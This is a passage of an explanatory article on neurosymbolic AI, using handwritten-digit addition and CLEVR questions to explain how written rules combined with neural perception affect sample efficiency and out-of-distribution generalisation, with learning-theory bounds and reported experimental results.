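# Out-of-distribution generalisation and sample efficiency in systems that combine learned perception with hand-written knowledge

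## What are these systems, and what are they expected to do better?

A neurosymbolic system is a computer program with two parts. The first is a neural network that turns raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into symbols. The second applies rules written by people to those symbols to compute an answer. The rules may be logical statements, a short program or a robot's planning model. The usual alternative is an end-to-end model, a neural network that learns to go straight from input to answer without written rules.

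Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, trace the design to the shortcomings of two older approaches. Purely rule-based programs required people to define every term by hand for every task, and they handled messy real-world data poorly. Deep learning automated much of that work, but it needs large datasets and produces answers that are hard to explain.

Researchers expect two benefits from the combination. The system should need less training data to reach a given accuracy (sample efficiency), and it should keep working on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, state both as hypotheses. Constraints that encode knowledge should shrink the set of functions that training has to choose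 among, so training should need less data. Explicit rules and reusable parts should help the system handle familiar elements in unfamiliar combinations. However, the second benefit depends on whether the written knowledge still holds in the new setting.

### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task that later work has often reused. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the only label is the sum of the two digits. A 4 next to a 5 has the label 9, with no note of which digit is which. An end-to-end model has to sort pairs of images into 19 classes, one for each sum from 0 to 18. The neurosymbolic version needs a network that sorts single images into ten classes, plus one line of code for addition.

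A *concept* is a symbol that the rules refer to and the network must recognise, such as "digit 4" or "digit 5" in the addition example. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example in which the concepts are "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian". The *concept extractor* is the neural network that assigns concepts to an input. The *background knowledge* is what people wrote and gave to the system, which in the addition example is the rule that the answer equals the first digit plus the second. *Answer-only supervision* means that the training data have labels for the final answer but not for the concepts. It is the common arrangement because paying people to label every concept in every image is expensive.

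The concept extractor outputs probabilities instead of a single reading, so the rules need a way to work with uncertain symbols. In the probabilistic version of the design, the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the readings that lead to it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, \text{rules map } c \text{ to } y} p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is an answer, and $c$ is a concept vector, which lists one value for each concept. Suppose the extractor gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 4 and 0.2 of being a 9, and the second image 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.3 of being a 6. The pair of images then has four possible readings.

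| First image | Second image | Probability of this reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 14 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 15 |

The system answers 9. Every sum outside the table gets a probability of zero. Each sum in the table comes from only one reading of the images, but when several readings give the same sum, the system adds their probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities treats the two images as independent, which suits this task. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice and that other neurosymbolic systems let concepts depend on one another.

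Two digits allow only 100 readings, but the number of readings grows exponentially with the number of concepts. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku grid of 81 handwritten digits whose only label is "valid" or "invalid". With nine possible values in each cell, the sum in the formula has more than $10^{77}$ terms. Much of the technical variety in the field comes from attempts to avoid computing that sum term by term.

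### How a labelled sum trains the digit reader

When the same two images have the label 9, the system gives the correct answer a probability of 0.56. Training tries to raise this probability, usually by minimising its negative logarithm, here 0.58. Because 0.56 is the product of the probabilities of the two digits, 0.8 and 0.7, raising the probability of "4" for the first image raises the answer's probability at a rate of 0.7, and raising the probability of "5" for the second raises it at a rate of 0.8. Backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, carries those rates into the digit reader. In the scheme of Manhaeve and colleagues, the network passes only probabilities to the logic and the logic passes only derivatives back, so neither needs access to the other's internal workings.

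Seibt and colleagues describe the same signal differently. The rules and the label turn the extractor's probabilities into corrected ones, and the network then trains on the corrected values as if they were labels. If we change the example so that the second image's remaining 0.3 goes to 0 instead of 6, two readings give 9. One is a 4 and a 5, with probability 0.56, and the other is a 9 and a 0, with probability 0.06. Dividing each by their total of 0.62 gives corrected probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. The target for "4" on the first image therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.90, and the target for "5" on the second rises from 0.7 to 0.90. Seibt and colleagues prove that training on these soft labels produces exactly the same gradient as differentiating through the rules, provided the system computes the corrected probabilities exactly.

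Some labels also carry more information than others. If an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, a label of 9 fits ten equally likely readings, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. The corrected probability of each digit is still 0.1, so the network learns nothing from the example. Labels of 0 and 18 each fit only one reading, while a label of 3 fits four and rules out every digit above 3. Learning can start from these more informative sums and spread to others. Once the network recognises zeros, for example, a zero in a pair labelled 7 identifies the other image as a 7. However, training rewards any reading that gives the correct sums, so the network can learn one that people did not intend, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

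### Ways to attach the rules

DeepProbLog, by Manhaeve and colleagues, builds the rules into a probabilistic logic layer on top of the network. It extends ProbLog, a language in which programmers assign probabilities to logical facts, by taking some of those probabilities from a neural network's output. For example, the network might give the fact "this image shows a 4" a probability of 0.8. To answer a query, such as whether two images add up to 9, the system collects every instance of a rule that could affect the answer and rewrites them as one logical formula. It then compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which it evaluates from the bottom up. Each node holds a probability and its derivatives, so one pass yields both the answer and the training signal. Compilation often makes the calculation manageable by sharing repeated parts, but in the worst case the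 circuit grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues explain that Scallop, a related language, can save time by keeping only the k most probable results.

A lighter approach leaves the network as it is and adds a penalty to the training objective. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines this penalty, the semantic loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a given constraint. Training minimises the existing loss plus the weighted semantic loss. The paper's simplest constraint is that exactly one class is true. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the classes are treated as independent, the probability that exactly one is true is 0.684, and the penalty is 0.38. With outputs of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the penalty drops to 0.04. The calculation doesn't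 use the correct class, so unlabelled images can contribute to training too.

For digit addition, Marconato and colleagues describe a version in which the network outputs both the digits and the sum, and the penalty pushes these outputs to agree. For the pair labelled 9, the penalty is again the negative logarithm of 0.56, which DeepProbLog also minimises. If training reaches its optimum, both methods produce a concept extractor that complies with the rules on the training data, and the methods differ only after training.

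Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), "and" becomes multiplication, so "the first image is a 4 and the second is a 5" is true to degree 0.56. The addition rule is that there exist two digits with the labelled sum such that the first image shows one and the second shows the other. "There exist" becomes a kind of average over the ten pairs that add up to 9. In the running example, nine of those pairs have a truth of 0, so a plain average gives 0.056, which represents "there exists" poorly. A generalised mean with an exponent of 6 puts more weight on the largest value and gives about 0.38. *Logic Tensor Networks* raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 6 during training, because a high exponent at the start favours whichever pair scores well under the random initial weights. Even so, about one run in five got stuck at the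 beginning. The published accuracies, including those for the end-to-end comparison, average the best 10 of 15 runs.

Fuzzy logic speeds up computation because it does not need to add up the probabilities of all concept vectors, but it is somewhat less faithful to the original rule. Marconato and colleagues point out that two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can become different mathematical functions, and that the best score under such a function may not correspond to any true-or-false solution of the rule.

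Abductive learning works backwards from the label by abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to the facts that would explain it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018) models the method on how Charles Bowditch deciphered Mayan numerals. He guessed what the glyphs meant, checked the guesses against calendar arithmetic and revised those that failed. The system follows the same steps. If the label in the running example is 14 but the extractor's best reading is 4 and 5, which add up to 9, the logic component lists the pairs that do give 14: 5 and 9, 6 and 8, 7 and 7, 8 and 6, 9 and 5. It selects 9 and 5, the pair closest to the extractor's reading, and the network trains on that pair as though a person had labelled it.

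Such a corrected reading is a pseudo-label. It commits to one reading, whereas the soft labels of *EM-NeSy* would spread their weight over every reading that fits. A wrong choice therefore enters training as a false label and can reinforce itself in later rounds. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast the room for error grows. When two two-digit numbers have a sum of 86, for example, 87 readings fit the label and only one is right. But the reasoning step can be any logic program, because no gradient has to pass through it. Dai's group used this freedom to let the machine learn part of the rules as well. Their training data were images of equations, each labelled correct or incorrect, and the system had to work out both what the symbols were and what operation the plus sign stood for.

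The last family runs a program or a planner on the output of a perception network. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built such a system to answer questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. One network converts the image into a table of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position. A second network translates the question into a sequence of operations, such as selecting the cubes and counting them. Ordinary Python code then executes that sequence on the table. The code has no learned parts, so the first network learned from labelled scenes, while the second learned from a few annotated programs and then by trial and error, with a correct answer as the reward. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) instead gives each object a probability of belonging to the set that an operation selects, so the system can learn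 the concepts themselves from question–answer pairs.

In robotics, the hand-written part is usually a planning model, which lists what each action requires and what it changes. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of controlling a robot on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In one, a symbolic planner works out the order of the moves and learned controllers carry them out. The other uses vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

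### Which systems still use the rules at test time

Once training ends, some of these systems go on consulting the rules for every answer and others throw them away.

| Way of attaching the rules | Source of the answer at test time | Can the answer contradict the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic layer (DeepProbLog) | Rules, applied to the extractor's probabilities | No |
| Penalty during training (semantic loss) | The network alone | Yes |
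| Fuzzy logic (Logic Tensor Networks) | Rules, applied to the most probable concepts | Sometimes |
| Corrected pseudo-labels (abductive learning) | Rules, applied to the predicted concepts | No |
| Program executor (Neural-Symbolic VQA) | A program, run on the table of objects | Only when the program fails and the system guesses |

Once the rules are dropped, an answer takes one pass through the network, and the compiled circuit no longer takes up memory. But Marra and colleagues stress that a penalty encourages compliance without enforcing it, because training can trade a little of the penalty against other goals. Marconato and colleagues add that even a penalty of exactly zero on the training data may not carry over to test data, let alone to OOD data. At test time, a system trained with semantic loss is in effect an end-to-end model, so an experiment on it measures how the rules affected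 the weights during training, not what the rules do when they compute the answer. Some toolkits support both uses. DomiKnowS, one of the three that Sinha and colleagues compare, can apply constraints in training, at prediction time through an optimisation solver, or both.

In systems that keep the rules, the rules guarantee only the step from concepts to answer. If the extractor misreads the 4 in 4 + 5 as a 9, the system will correctly add 9 and 5 and give the wrong answer, 14.

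### Four kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers different situations, and a system can do well in one and badly in another. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models, sorts shifts by which part of the data distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. Under what the review calls label shift, the right answer to a given input changes. Under full shift, both change. A neurosymbolic system has concepts between input and answer, so a finer division into four kinds is useful. Digit addition can illustrate all four.

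Combination shift means that test cases combine familiar parts in ways absent from training. Suppose the training pairs include many 4s and 5s but never a 4 with a 5. A test on 4 + 5 is then a combination shift, even though both digits appear in training and so do other pairs that sum to 9.

Size shift means that test cases contain more objects, digits or reasoning steps than the training cases. A system trained on single digits might be tested on 38 + 25, with two images for each number. Manhaeve and colleagues present the ability to handle this shift as an advantage of their design, because the program can process longer lists of digits without changes to the digit network or further training.

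Under perceptual shift, the test inputs look or sound different from the training inputs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) tests a version of this with models trained to predict whether the sum of eleven MNIST digits exceeded a quarter of the largest possible sum. At test time, it replaced the handwritten digits with digits from photographs of house numbers but kept the arithmetic the same.

Rule shift means that different rules hold in the test setting. A system trained to add handwritten digits might be shown the same images but have to give their difference, or the last digit of their sum, so that a 4 and a 6 give 0 instead of 10. In a less artificial example from Marconato and colleagues, a car learns to stop for pedestrians and red lights, and is then used in emergencies, when it may pass a red light as long as no pedestrian is on the road.

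In the formula, combination and size shift change which concept vectors $c$ appear. Perceptual shift changes how the input $x$ relates to the concepts, and rule shift changes how the concepts relate to the answer $y$. Real deployments can involve more than one of these shifts, as when a system trained on single handwritten digits has to add long numbers from street photographs.

### What counts as a sample

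Sample efficiency describes how little training data a system needs to reach a given accuracy. Experimenters can compare how much data different systems need to reach the same accuracy, or how accurate they are when trained on the same amount of data. *ConceptACT*, a study of robots that learn by imitation, trains each method on 33, 50, 66, 83 and 100 per cent of the available human demonstrations and compares how soon each one reaches the target performance. Testing several amounts of data is more informative than testing one, because two methods that perform very differently with little data may perform equally well with more.

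It is harder to decide what counts as a sample, even in digit addition. MNIST's 60,000 training images make 60,000 samples if people label each digit, 30,000 if they label the sum of each pair, and 15,000 if they label the sum of two two-digit numbers. The images are the same each time, but the last scheme uses three quarters fewer labels than the first. Its labels also contain less information in total, because different digits can give the same sum. The information falls by less than three quarters, however, because a sum can take more values than a single digit.

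The word "sample" can refer to at least five kinds of data. Answer labels give the final result, such as a sum. Concept labels give the intermediate symbols, such as each digit or the presence of a pedestrian. Program annotations pair a question with the sequence of operations that answers it. Demonstrations are recordings of a person carrying out a task. Pretraining data are whatever a network learned from before the experiment began. For a large pretrained model, they can far exceed all the other data combined and still be left out of the count. The vision-language-action models in the Towers of Hanoi comparison were pretrained, so counting only demonstrations would leave out their pretraining data.

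The CLEVR system of Yi and colleagues shows how much sample efficiency depends on which samples are counted. Its headline figure is 270 program annotations, three for each of the 90 question templates in the dataset. It also used 4,000 generated images with labelled objects to train the scene parser, and the full set of question–answer pairs to refine the question parser. It could use 9,000 question–answer pairs instead of the full set, but then every pair needed an annotated program. MAC, an end-to-end model in the same comparison, reached high accuracy with no program annotations, so a count of programs alone would rank it as more sample-efficient.

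Counts of training data do not include the hand-written rules. Some rules are easy to write, such as addition, which takes one line of code that anyone can write. But a planning model for a robot, or a set of operations that covers every question in a dataset, takes expert time that an end-to-end model does not need. A fair comparison includes how much of each kind of data each system used and what people had to write by hand.

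## Why should written rules reduce the number of examples needed?

Written rules are expected to reduce the amount of training data needed, a view also found in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026). This expectation rests on learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates the number of training examples to the error on new data. Training picks one function from a set of candidates, and each labelled example eliminates some of the wrong ones. If rules eliminate some candidates in advance, fewer are left for the examples to eliminate.

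### Counting the candidate functions

Let $H$ be a finite set of candidate functions that includes the correct one, and suppose that training always returns a function that fits every example. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that function is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

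The proof bounds the chance that a bad function fits all the examples. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such functions, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of $|H|$, a rule has to eliminate a huge share of the functions in $H$ to lower it much. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, halving $H$ lowers the bound by only about 14 examples.

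Digit addition shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the images are already sorted into ten groups, one for each digit, but the groups are unlabelled. An end-to-end model must learn a table with 100 cells, one for each ordered pair of groups. Each cell can hold any of 19 sums, so there are $19^{100}$ possible tables. A neurosymbolic system already has the addition rule and only needs to learn which digit each group represents. Each of the ten groups can be assigned any of ten digits, so there are $10^{10}$ possible assignments. The table below gives the bound for both systems with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set to 0.05, and includes two other cases for comparison.

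| Knowledge written into the system | Candidate functions | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $19^{100}$ | about 5,950 |
| The order of the images does not matter | $19^{55}$ | about 3,300 |
| The addition rule | $10^{10}$ | about 520 |
| The addition rule, and no two groups show the same digit | $10!$ | about 360 |

The figures of 5,950 and 520 are upper bounds, and the real requirements are much lower. If all 100 pairs are equally likely, a table that records the sum for each pair covers, on average, 95 per cent of the pairs after about 300 examples. With the addition rule, a few dozen examples are usually enough, so the rule still saves most of them. For instance, two images from the same group with the label 8 must both be 4s, and subtraction then identifies any group that appears in a pair with a 4.

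The 5 per cent is the share of wrong sums, not wrong digits. For addition this makes little difference, because if the digits are equally common, one misnamed group makes the sum wrong in 19 of the 100 pairs. A system with fewer than 5 per cent wrong sums must therefore have named every group correctly. This is not true of every rule. If the label recorded only whether the sum was odd or even, a system could swap 4 and 6 and never give a wrong answer.

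Longer numbers widen the gap. Two $N$-digit numbers have $2 \cdot 10^N - 1$ possible sums, which is 199 for two-digit numbers and 19,999 for four-digit numbers. A table for two-digit numbers has 10,000 cells, and its bound rises to about 1.06 million examples. The digit reader still has ten classes, so its bound stays at 520. However, this comparison exaggerates the weakness of end-to-end models, because a real network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs and so doesn't fill in each cell separately.

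The example also leaves out sorting the images, which both kinds of system have to learn. In theory, a neural network can represent infinitely many functions, which makes $\ln|H|$ useless, according to course notes from the University of Washington. Theorists instead use other measures of size, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the functions in a set can label in every possible combination of yes and no.

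### Learning from hints

Adding such knowledge to a neural network's training goes back at least to *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990). A hint is any side information about the function to be learned. In *Monotonicity Hints*, for example, Sill and Abu-Mostafa used the knowledge that an output only rises or only falls as certain inputs increase, and applied it to credit card applications. In *Hints and the VC Dimension* (1993), Abu-Mostafa worked out how a hint changes the VC dimension of the set of candidate functions.

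A network may need extra examples to learn the hint itself. In Abu-Mostafa's *A Method for Learning from Hints*, the network learns hints from examples, alongside ordinary examples of the function. To teach it that the order of the images doesn't matter, training could present the same two images in both orders and penalise any difference between the outputs. These pairs need no labels, but the network still needs enough of them to learn the hint. The 1993 analysis therefore gives the hint its own VC dimension, which helps to estimate how many examples the network needs to learn it. A network also needs examples to learn to satisfy a penalty such as the semantic loss. A system that runs an addition program needs no examples to learn addition, because the program is correct before training starts.

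### The price of labelling only the answer

The counting argument covers errors in the answer. In *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, He and Li (2025) asked when a system trained only on answers also learns the right concepts.

Even for addition, a very flexible network can fit all the labels without reading every image correctly. For example, it could misread the 4 and 5 in one training pair as a 3 and a 6, which have the same sum, and read every other image correctly. He and Li rule this out by assuming that the network reads all images of one concept the same way and images of different concepts differently. This is the grouping from the digit example, with the added condition that no two groups share a name. They expect pretraining to produce roughly such groups, so they pretrained the networks in their experiments.

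Once the groups are fixed, the system only has to work out which concept each one stands for. He and Li treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which every variable needs a value and the values must meet certain conditions. They call it the derived constraint satisfaction problem of the task. Each group is a variable, the concepts are the possible values, and each training example adds a condition. If one image from group A and one from group B have the label 9, then A + B = 9. If two images from group A have the label 8, then A + A = 8, so A = 4 and B = 5.

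The main theorem is that the task is learnable exactly when the puzzle has one solution. If it has several, they all fit every possible training example, so more data can't help identify the right one. Before training, an ordinary constraint solver can check whether there is only one solution.

For learnable tasks, the theorem also gives a sufficient number of examples:

$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{B}|}{\varepsilon}$$

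Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of concept sequences, such as "4, 5", that can occur, and $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the probability of each. Besides the grouping, the theorem assumes that the puzzle has at least one solution, that $\mathcal{B}$ is finite and that $\kappa$ is above zero. Once every sequence has appeared, only the correct naming is left, so the proof bounds the chance that a sequence is still missing. After $N$ examples, a given sequence is missing with probability at most $e^{-\kappa N}$, so the chance that any is missing is at most $|\mathcal{B}|e^{-\kappa N}$. When $N$ meets the theorem's bound, this chance is smaller than $\varepsilon$.

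For single-digit addition with equally common digits, $|\mathcal{B}|$ is 100 and $\kappa$ is 0.01, which gives about 760 examples at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. This is more than the 520 from the counting argument, but it guarantees correct digits as well as correct sums. For two-digit numbers, the same formula gives about 122,000 examples, although there are still only ten digits to identify. Most of that increase comes from the method of proof, since a small fraction of the 10,000 sequences would be enough to identify the digits.

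When the puzzle has several solutions, He and Li instead bound the concept error averaged over those solutions. Let $L$ be the number of concepts and $d$ the number of groups whose names differ between solutions. With unlimited data and equally common concepts, the average error is at most $d/L$. Suppose the label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 9. The digits 0 and 9 are then interchangeable, so $d/L$ is 2/10. For exclusive or, where the label indicates only whether two binary digits differ, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves every answer correct, so $d/L$ is 1.

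The rule that gives only the last digit of a sum has the same weakness. A system that reads every digit as five more than it is, wrapping round after 9, gets every answer right while misreading every digit. For example, it reads a 4 and a 6 as a 9 and a 1, but the last digit of the sum is 0 either way.

Two unlearnable tasks can become learnable when the same network trains on both. Remainders after division by 3 leave the digits ambiguous, and so do remainders after division by 4, but together they leave only one solution. Remainders after division by 2 and by 3 are not enough, because 0 and 6 have the same remainders, as do 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. He and Li's experiments on MNIST digits matched both predictions.

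### How much one label reveals about several images

In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) had studied the same problem without assuming that the network groups its images. They wanted a guarantee that would hold for any distribution of images, including one in which the same image appears every time. For a rule that combines $M$ images read by one network, this requires that if all $M$ images show the same concept, changing them all to another concept changes the answer. Addition meets this condition (for example, 4 + 4 differs from 7 + 7), but exclusive or does not, because two 0s and two 1s give the same result.

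The two theories disagree about subtraction, for example. It fails the condition of Wang and colleagues because 4 − 4 and 7 − 7 are both 0, so a training set that paired only identical digits would give no information about which digits they were. He and Li assume that every pair turns up eventually. Subtraction is then learnable, because adding the same amount to every digit would preserve all the differences but push some digits outside the range from 0 to 9. He and Li also object that the earlier condition requires inputs in which every concept is the same, and many tasks have no such inputs. A row of a solved Sudoku, for instance, never contains the same digit twice.

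Wang and colleagues also show that some learnable rules can need far more examples than others. Their general bound has a leading factor of $c^{2M-2}/\varepsilon^M$, where $c$ is the number of concepts, $M$ is the number of images and $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted concept error. With ten digits and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, this factor is 40,000 for two images and 160 billion for four. It grows so fast because some mistakes rarely affect the answer. If the answer is wrong only when the network misreads both images, a network that misreads 10 per cent of images may get only 1 per cent of its answers wrong.

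Sums avoid this problem because changing any one digit always changes the sum. For rules with this property, the leading factor falls to $1/\varepsilon$, or 20, whatever the number of images. Products don't have this property because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, so a misreading that a sum label would reveal can go undetected with a product label. The full bounds also include constants, logarithms and a measure of the network's complexity, so these factors are useful for comparing rules but not for planning a dataset.

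Wang and colleagues tested systems on labels that were weighted sums of two digits, where the systems also had to work out the weights. With 4,000 such labels, DeepProbLog recognised 96 per cent of single digits and a similar system, NeuroLog, recognised 97 per cent. A network trained on 4,000 individually labelled digits reached 93 per cent, and one trained on 8,000 reached 96 per cent. Since 4,000 pairs contain 8,000 images, the systems trained on weighted sums did as well as the network trained on the same number of images, with half as many labels. But an abductive learning system given 10,000 weighted sums reached only 9 per cent, no better than guessing. The theory assumes that training finds a function that fits the data, which some methods fail to do.

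The written rule mattered more as the number of images per label grew. With four images per label and unknown weights, the best system reached 51 per cent accuracy after 10,000 examples, or 78 per cent if it had first trained on 16 labelled digits. When Wang and colleagues supplied the weights, accuracy exceeded 98 per cent even with ten images per label.

A single accuracy figure can also hide differences between concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) describes later work by Tsamoura and colleagues, who derived a separate error bound for each concept. These bounds don't need the condition about identical concepts. They show that a rule can make some concepts much harder to learn than others, even if all are equally common in the data.

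### Matching the steps of the computation

Another explanation starts from the structure of the task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, studied networks made of several learned modules. Such a network aligns with an algorithm if each module only has to learn one simple step of it. They measured alignment by multiplying the number of modules by the number of examples needed to learn the hardest module, so a lower value means better alignment.

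The main example is finding the shortest path between two points. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves this by repeating one update: it takes the shortest distance found so far to each neighbouring point, adds the length of the last step and keeps the smallest total. A graph neural network applies the same learned module to every pair of objects and repeats this several times, so the module only needs to learn that update, whereas a plain network that takes in all the objects at once has to learn the whole loop. On the simpler task of adding up the squared differences between all pairs of $\ell$ objects, the bound on the number of examples needed is larger for the plain network than for the graph network by a factor on the order of $\ell^2$.

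Xu and colleagues asked networks for the difference in value between the most and least valuable items in a set. A plain network reached 9 per cent accuracy on new sets. When the researchers sorted the items by value first, it reached 100 per cent, because it only had to learn to find the difference between the first and last values. In a neurosymbolic system, the network has even less to learn, because the written program leaves it only the task of reading the input.

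However, the theorem behind this account doesn't cover answer-only supervision. It assumes that the modules train one after another and that each has correct labels for its own step, which in a neurosymbolic system would mean labelled concepts. It also assumes that small changes in a module's input or training data cause only small changes in its output. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, notes that the bound for the full network holds in a simplified setting.

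Experiments without the intermediate labels showed the same pattern. On a version of the shortest-path task with unknown costs, Xu and colleagues doubled the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples. Accuracy rose by 23 per cent for a graph network with four rounds of updates and by 0.2 per cent for a poorly aligned network. This supports the link between structure and sample efficiency, but it is only indirect evidence about written rules because these networks all learned their steps from data.

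### When a rule changes what the network learns

The counting argument gives every candidate function equal weight, although training is much more likely to produce some functions than others. Most of the $19^{100}$ addition tables are arbitrary lists of sums that a network would be very unlikely to learn, so excluding them with a rule helps little. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) accounts for this by assigning each function the probability that training from a random start ends with it. The analysis applies to rules used during training, as in the semantic loss, and assumes that the network can fit both the data and the rules.

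Adding a rule makes a difference only if some of the functions that fit the data break it. The rule removes those functions, which makes the others more likely. Suppose that 20 per cent of training runs end with the correct function and 50 per cent end with functions that break the rule. Adding the rule raises the correct function's share to 40 per cent, assuming the relative chances of the remaining functions stay the same.

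The most useful rules exclude wrong functions that training would otherwise be likely to find. Many researchers think neural networks favour simple functions, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense show that, if they do, a rule helps most when it excludes simple but wrong ones. Excluding a few of these can help more than excluding a vast number of complicated functions.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense caution that neither assumption may hold exactly. A new rule changes the quantity that training minimises, sometimes in complicated ways, and it can make the correct function harder to reach even though the rule is true. They offer no experiments, so the analysis explains how a rule could help without showing how often it does.

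### The rules must be true and informative

All these arguments assume that the rules allow the correct function. If a false rule excludes it, the 520 examples for digit addition no longer guarantee anything, because there may be no naming that fits the data. *Lecture-06*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, explains another bound for this case, in which the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. For the $10^{10}$ namings, this bound gives about 5,340 examples, nearly as many as the 5,950 for a system with no rules. It also guarantees only that the error on new data will be close to the error on the training data, which may itself be high.

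A true rule also has to be informative about the concepts. The rule that two digits never add up to more than 18 is true, but it excludes none of the $19^{100}$ possible tables of answers. The last-digit rule excludes nearly all of them. The counting argument again gives 520 examples for correct answers, but no number of examples can guarantee that the system reads even one digit correctly.

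## How many examples have written rules saved in experiments?

On two standard tasks, systems with written rules have needed about a tenth as many examples as systems without them, and on a harder version of one of those tasks, less than a hundredth as many. But the systems with rules usually also received other help, such as labelled scenes or an object detector, and most of the experiments do not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of that help.

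### Digit addition

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) is a longer paper on the system that Manhaeve and colleagues introduced. It compares DeepProbLog with an end-to-end convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images, at adding two MNIST digits.

| Training pairs | Accuracy of convolutional network | Accuracy of DeepProbLog | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
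|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% | 43.6 | 2.3 |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% | 3.7 | 2.3 |

With 3,000 pairs, DeepProbLog came within about a point of what the convolutional network achieved with 30,000. The counting argument gave a similar ratio for this task (520 examples against 5,950), but the match is partly luck, because that argument did not account for learning to recognise digits.

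The accuracy gap between DeepProbLog and the convolutional network shrank from 44 percentage points with 300 training pairs to 4 with 30,000. But the convolutional network made more than twice as many errors as DeepProbLog at every training size, and the ratio was the same at 30,000 pairs as at 300. The curve stops at 30,000 pairs because they use all 60,000 MNIST training images.

The rule's advantage was much larger with two-digit numbers. With 150 examples, DeepProbLog got 72.7 per cent of the sums right and the convolutional network 0.8 per cent. With 1,500 examples, the figures were 87.2 and 1.3 per cent. A system that always answered 99, the most common sum, would be right about 1 per cent of the time, so the convolutional network had learned almost nothing. With 15,000 examples it reached 60.9 per cent, still below DeepProbLog's result with 150. This fits the counting argument that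 the gap widens as the numbers get longer.

The rule also made wrong labels less harmful. When the researchers replaced 60 per cent of the labels on single-digit pairs with random sums, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 93 to 53 per cent, while DeepProbLog's fell only from 97 to 93. This is probably because every label gives evidence about the same ten digits, so the correct labels outweigh the random ones after fewer examples. With 80 per cent random labels, DeepProbLog fell to 46 per cent, but a version whose program accounted for random labels reached 73 per cent.

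DeepProbLog's average with 300 pairs is less reliable than the others. Its standard deviation across runs was 25 points, which suggests that the system learned to recognise the digits in some runs but not in others. The 150 two-digit examples also contain 600 images, but the standard deviation there was only 3 points. If errors on different digits are independent, the system's 72.7 per cent accuracy on two-digit sums means that it read about 92 per cent of digits correctly, compared with about 82 per cent in the single-digit experiment. It read digits more accurately with half as many labels, probably because a two-digit sum narrows down the digits further than a single-digit sum does.

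### Questions about rendered scenes

According to *DDRprog* (2018), CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, has 100,000 images and a million question–answer pairs. About 70,000 of the images and 700,000 of the questions are for training. Software generates the questions from templates, so each one comes with the exact sequence of operations that answers it. The designers wanted to test reasoning, and according to *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (2022), they tried to remove biases that would let a system guess the answer without it.

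*DDRprog* notes that researchers soon solved CLEVR both with and without the annotated programs. When trained on all the data, Yi and colleagues' system answered 99.8 per cent of questions correctly, and MAC, the end-to-end model, answered 98.9 per cent. The differences are much larger when training data are scarce.

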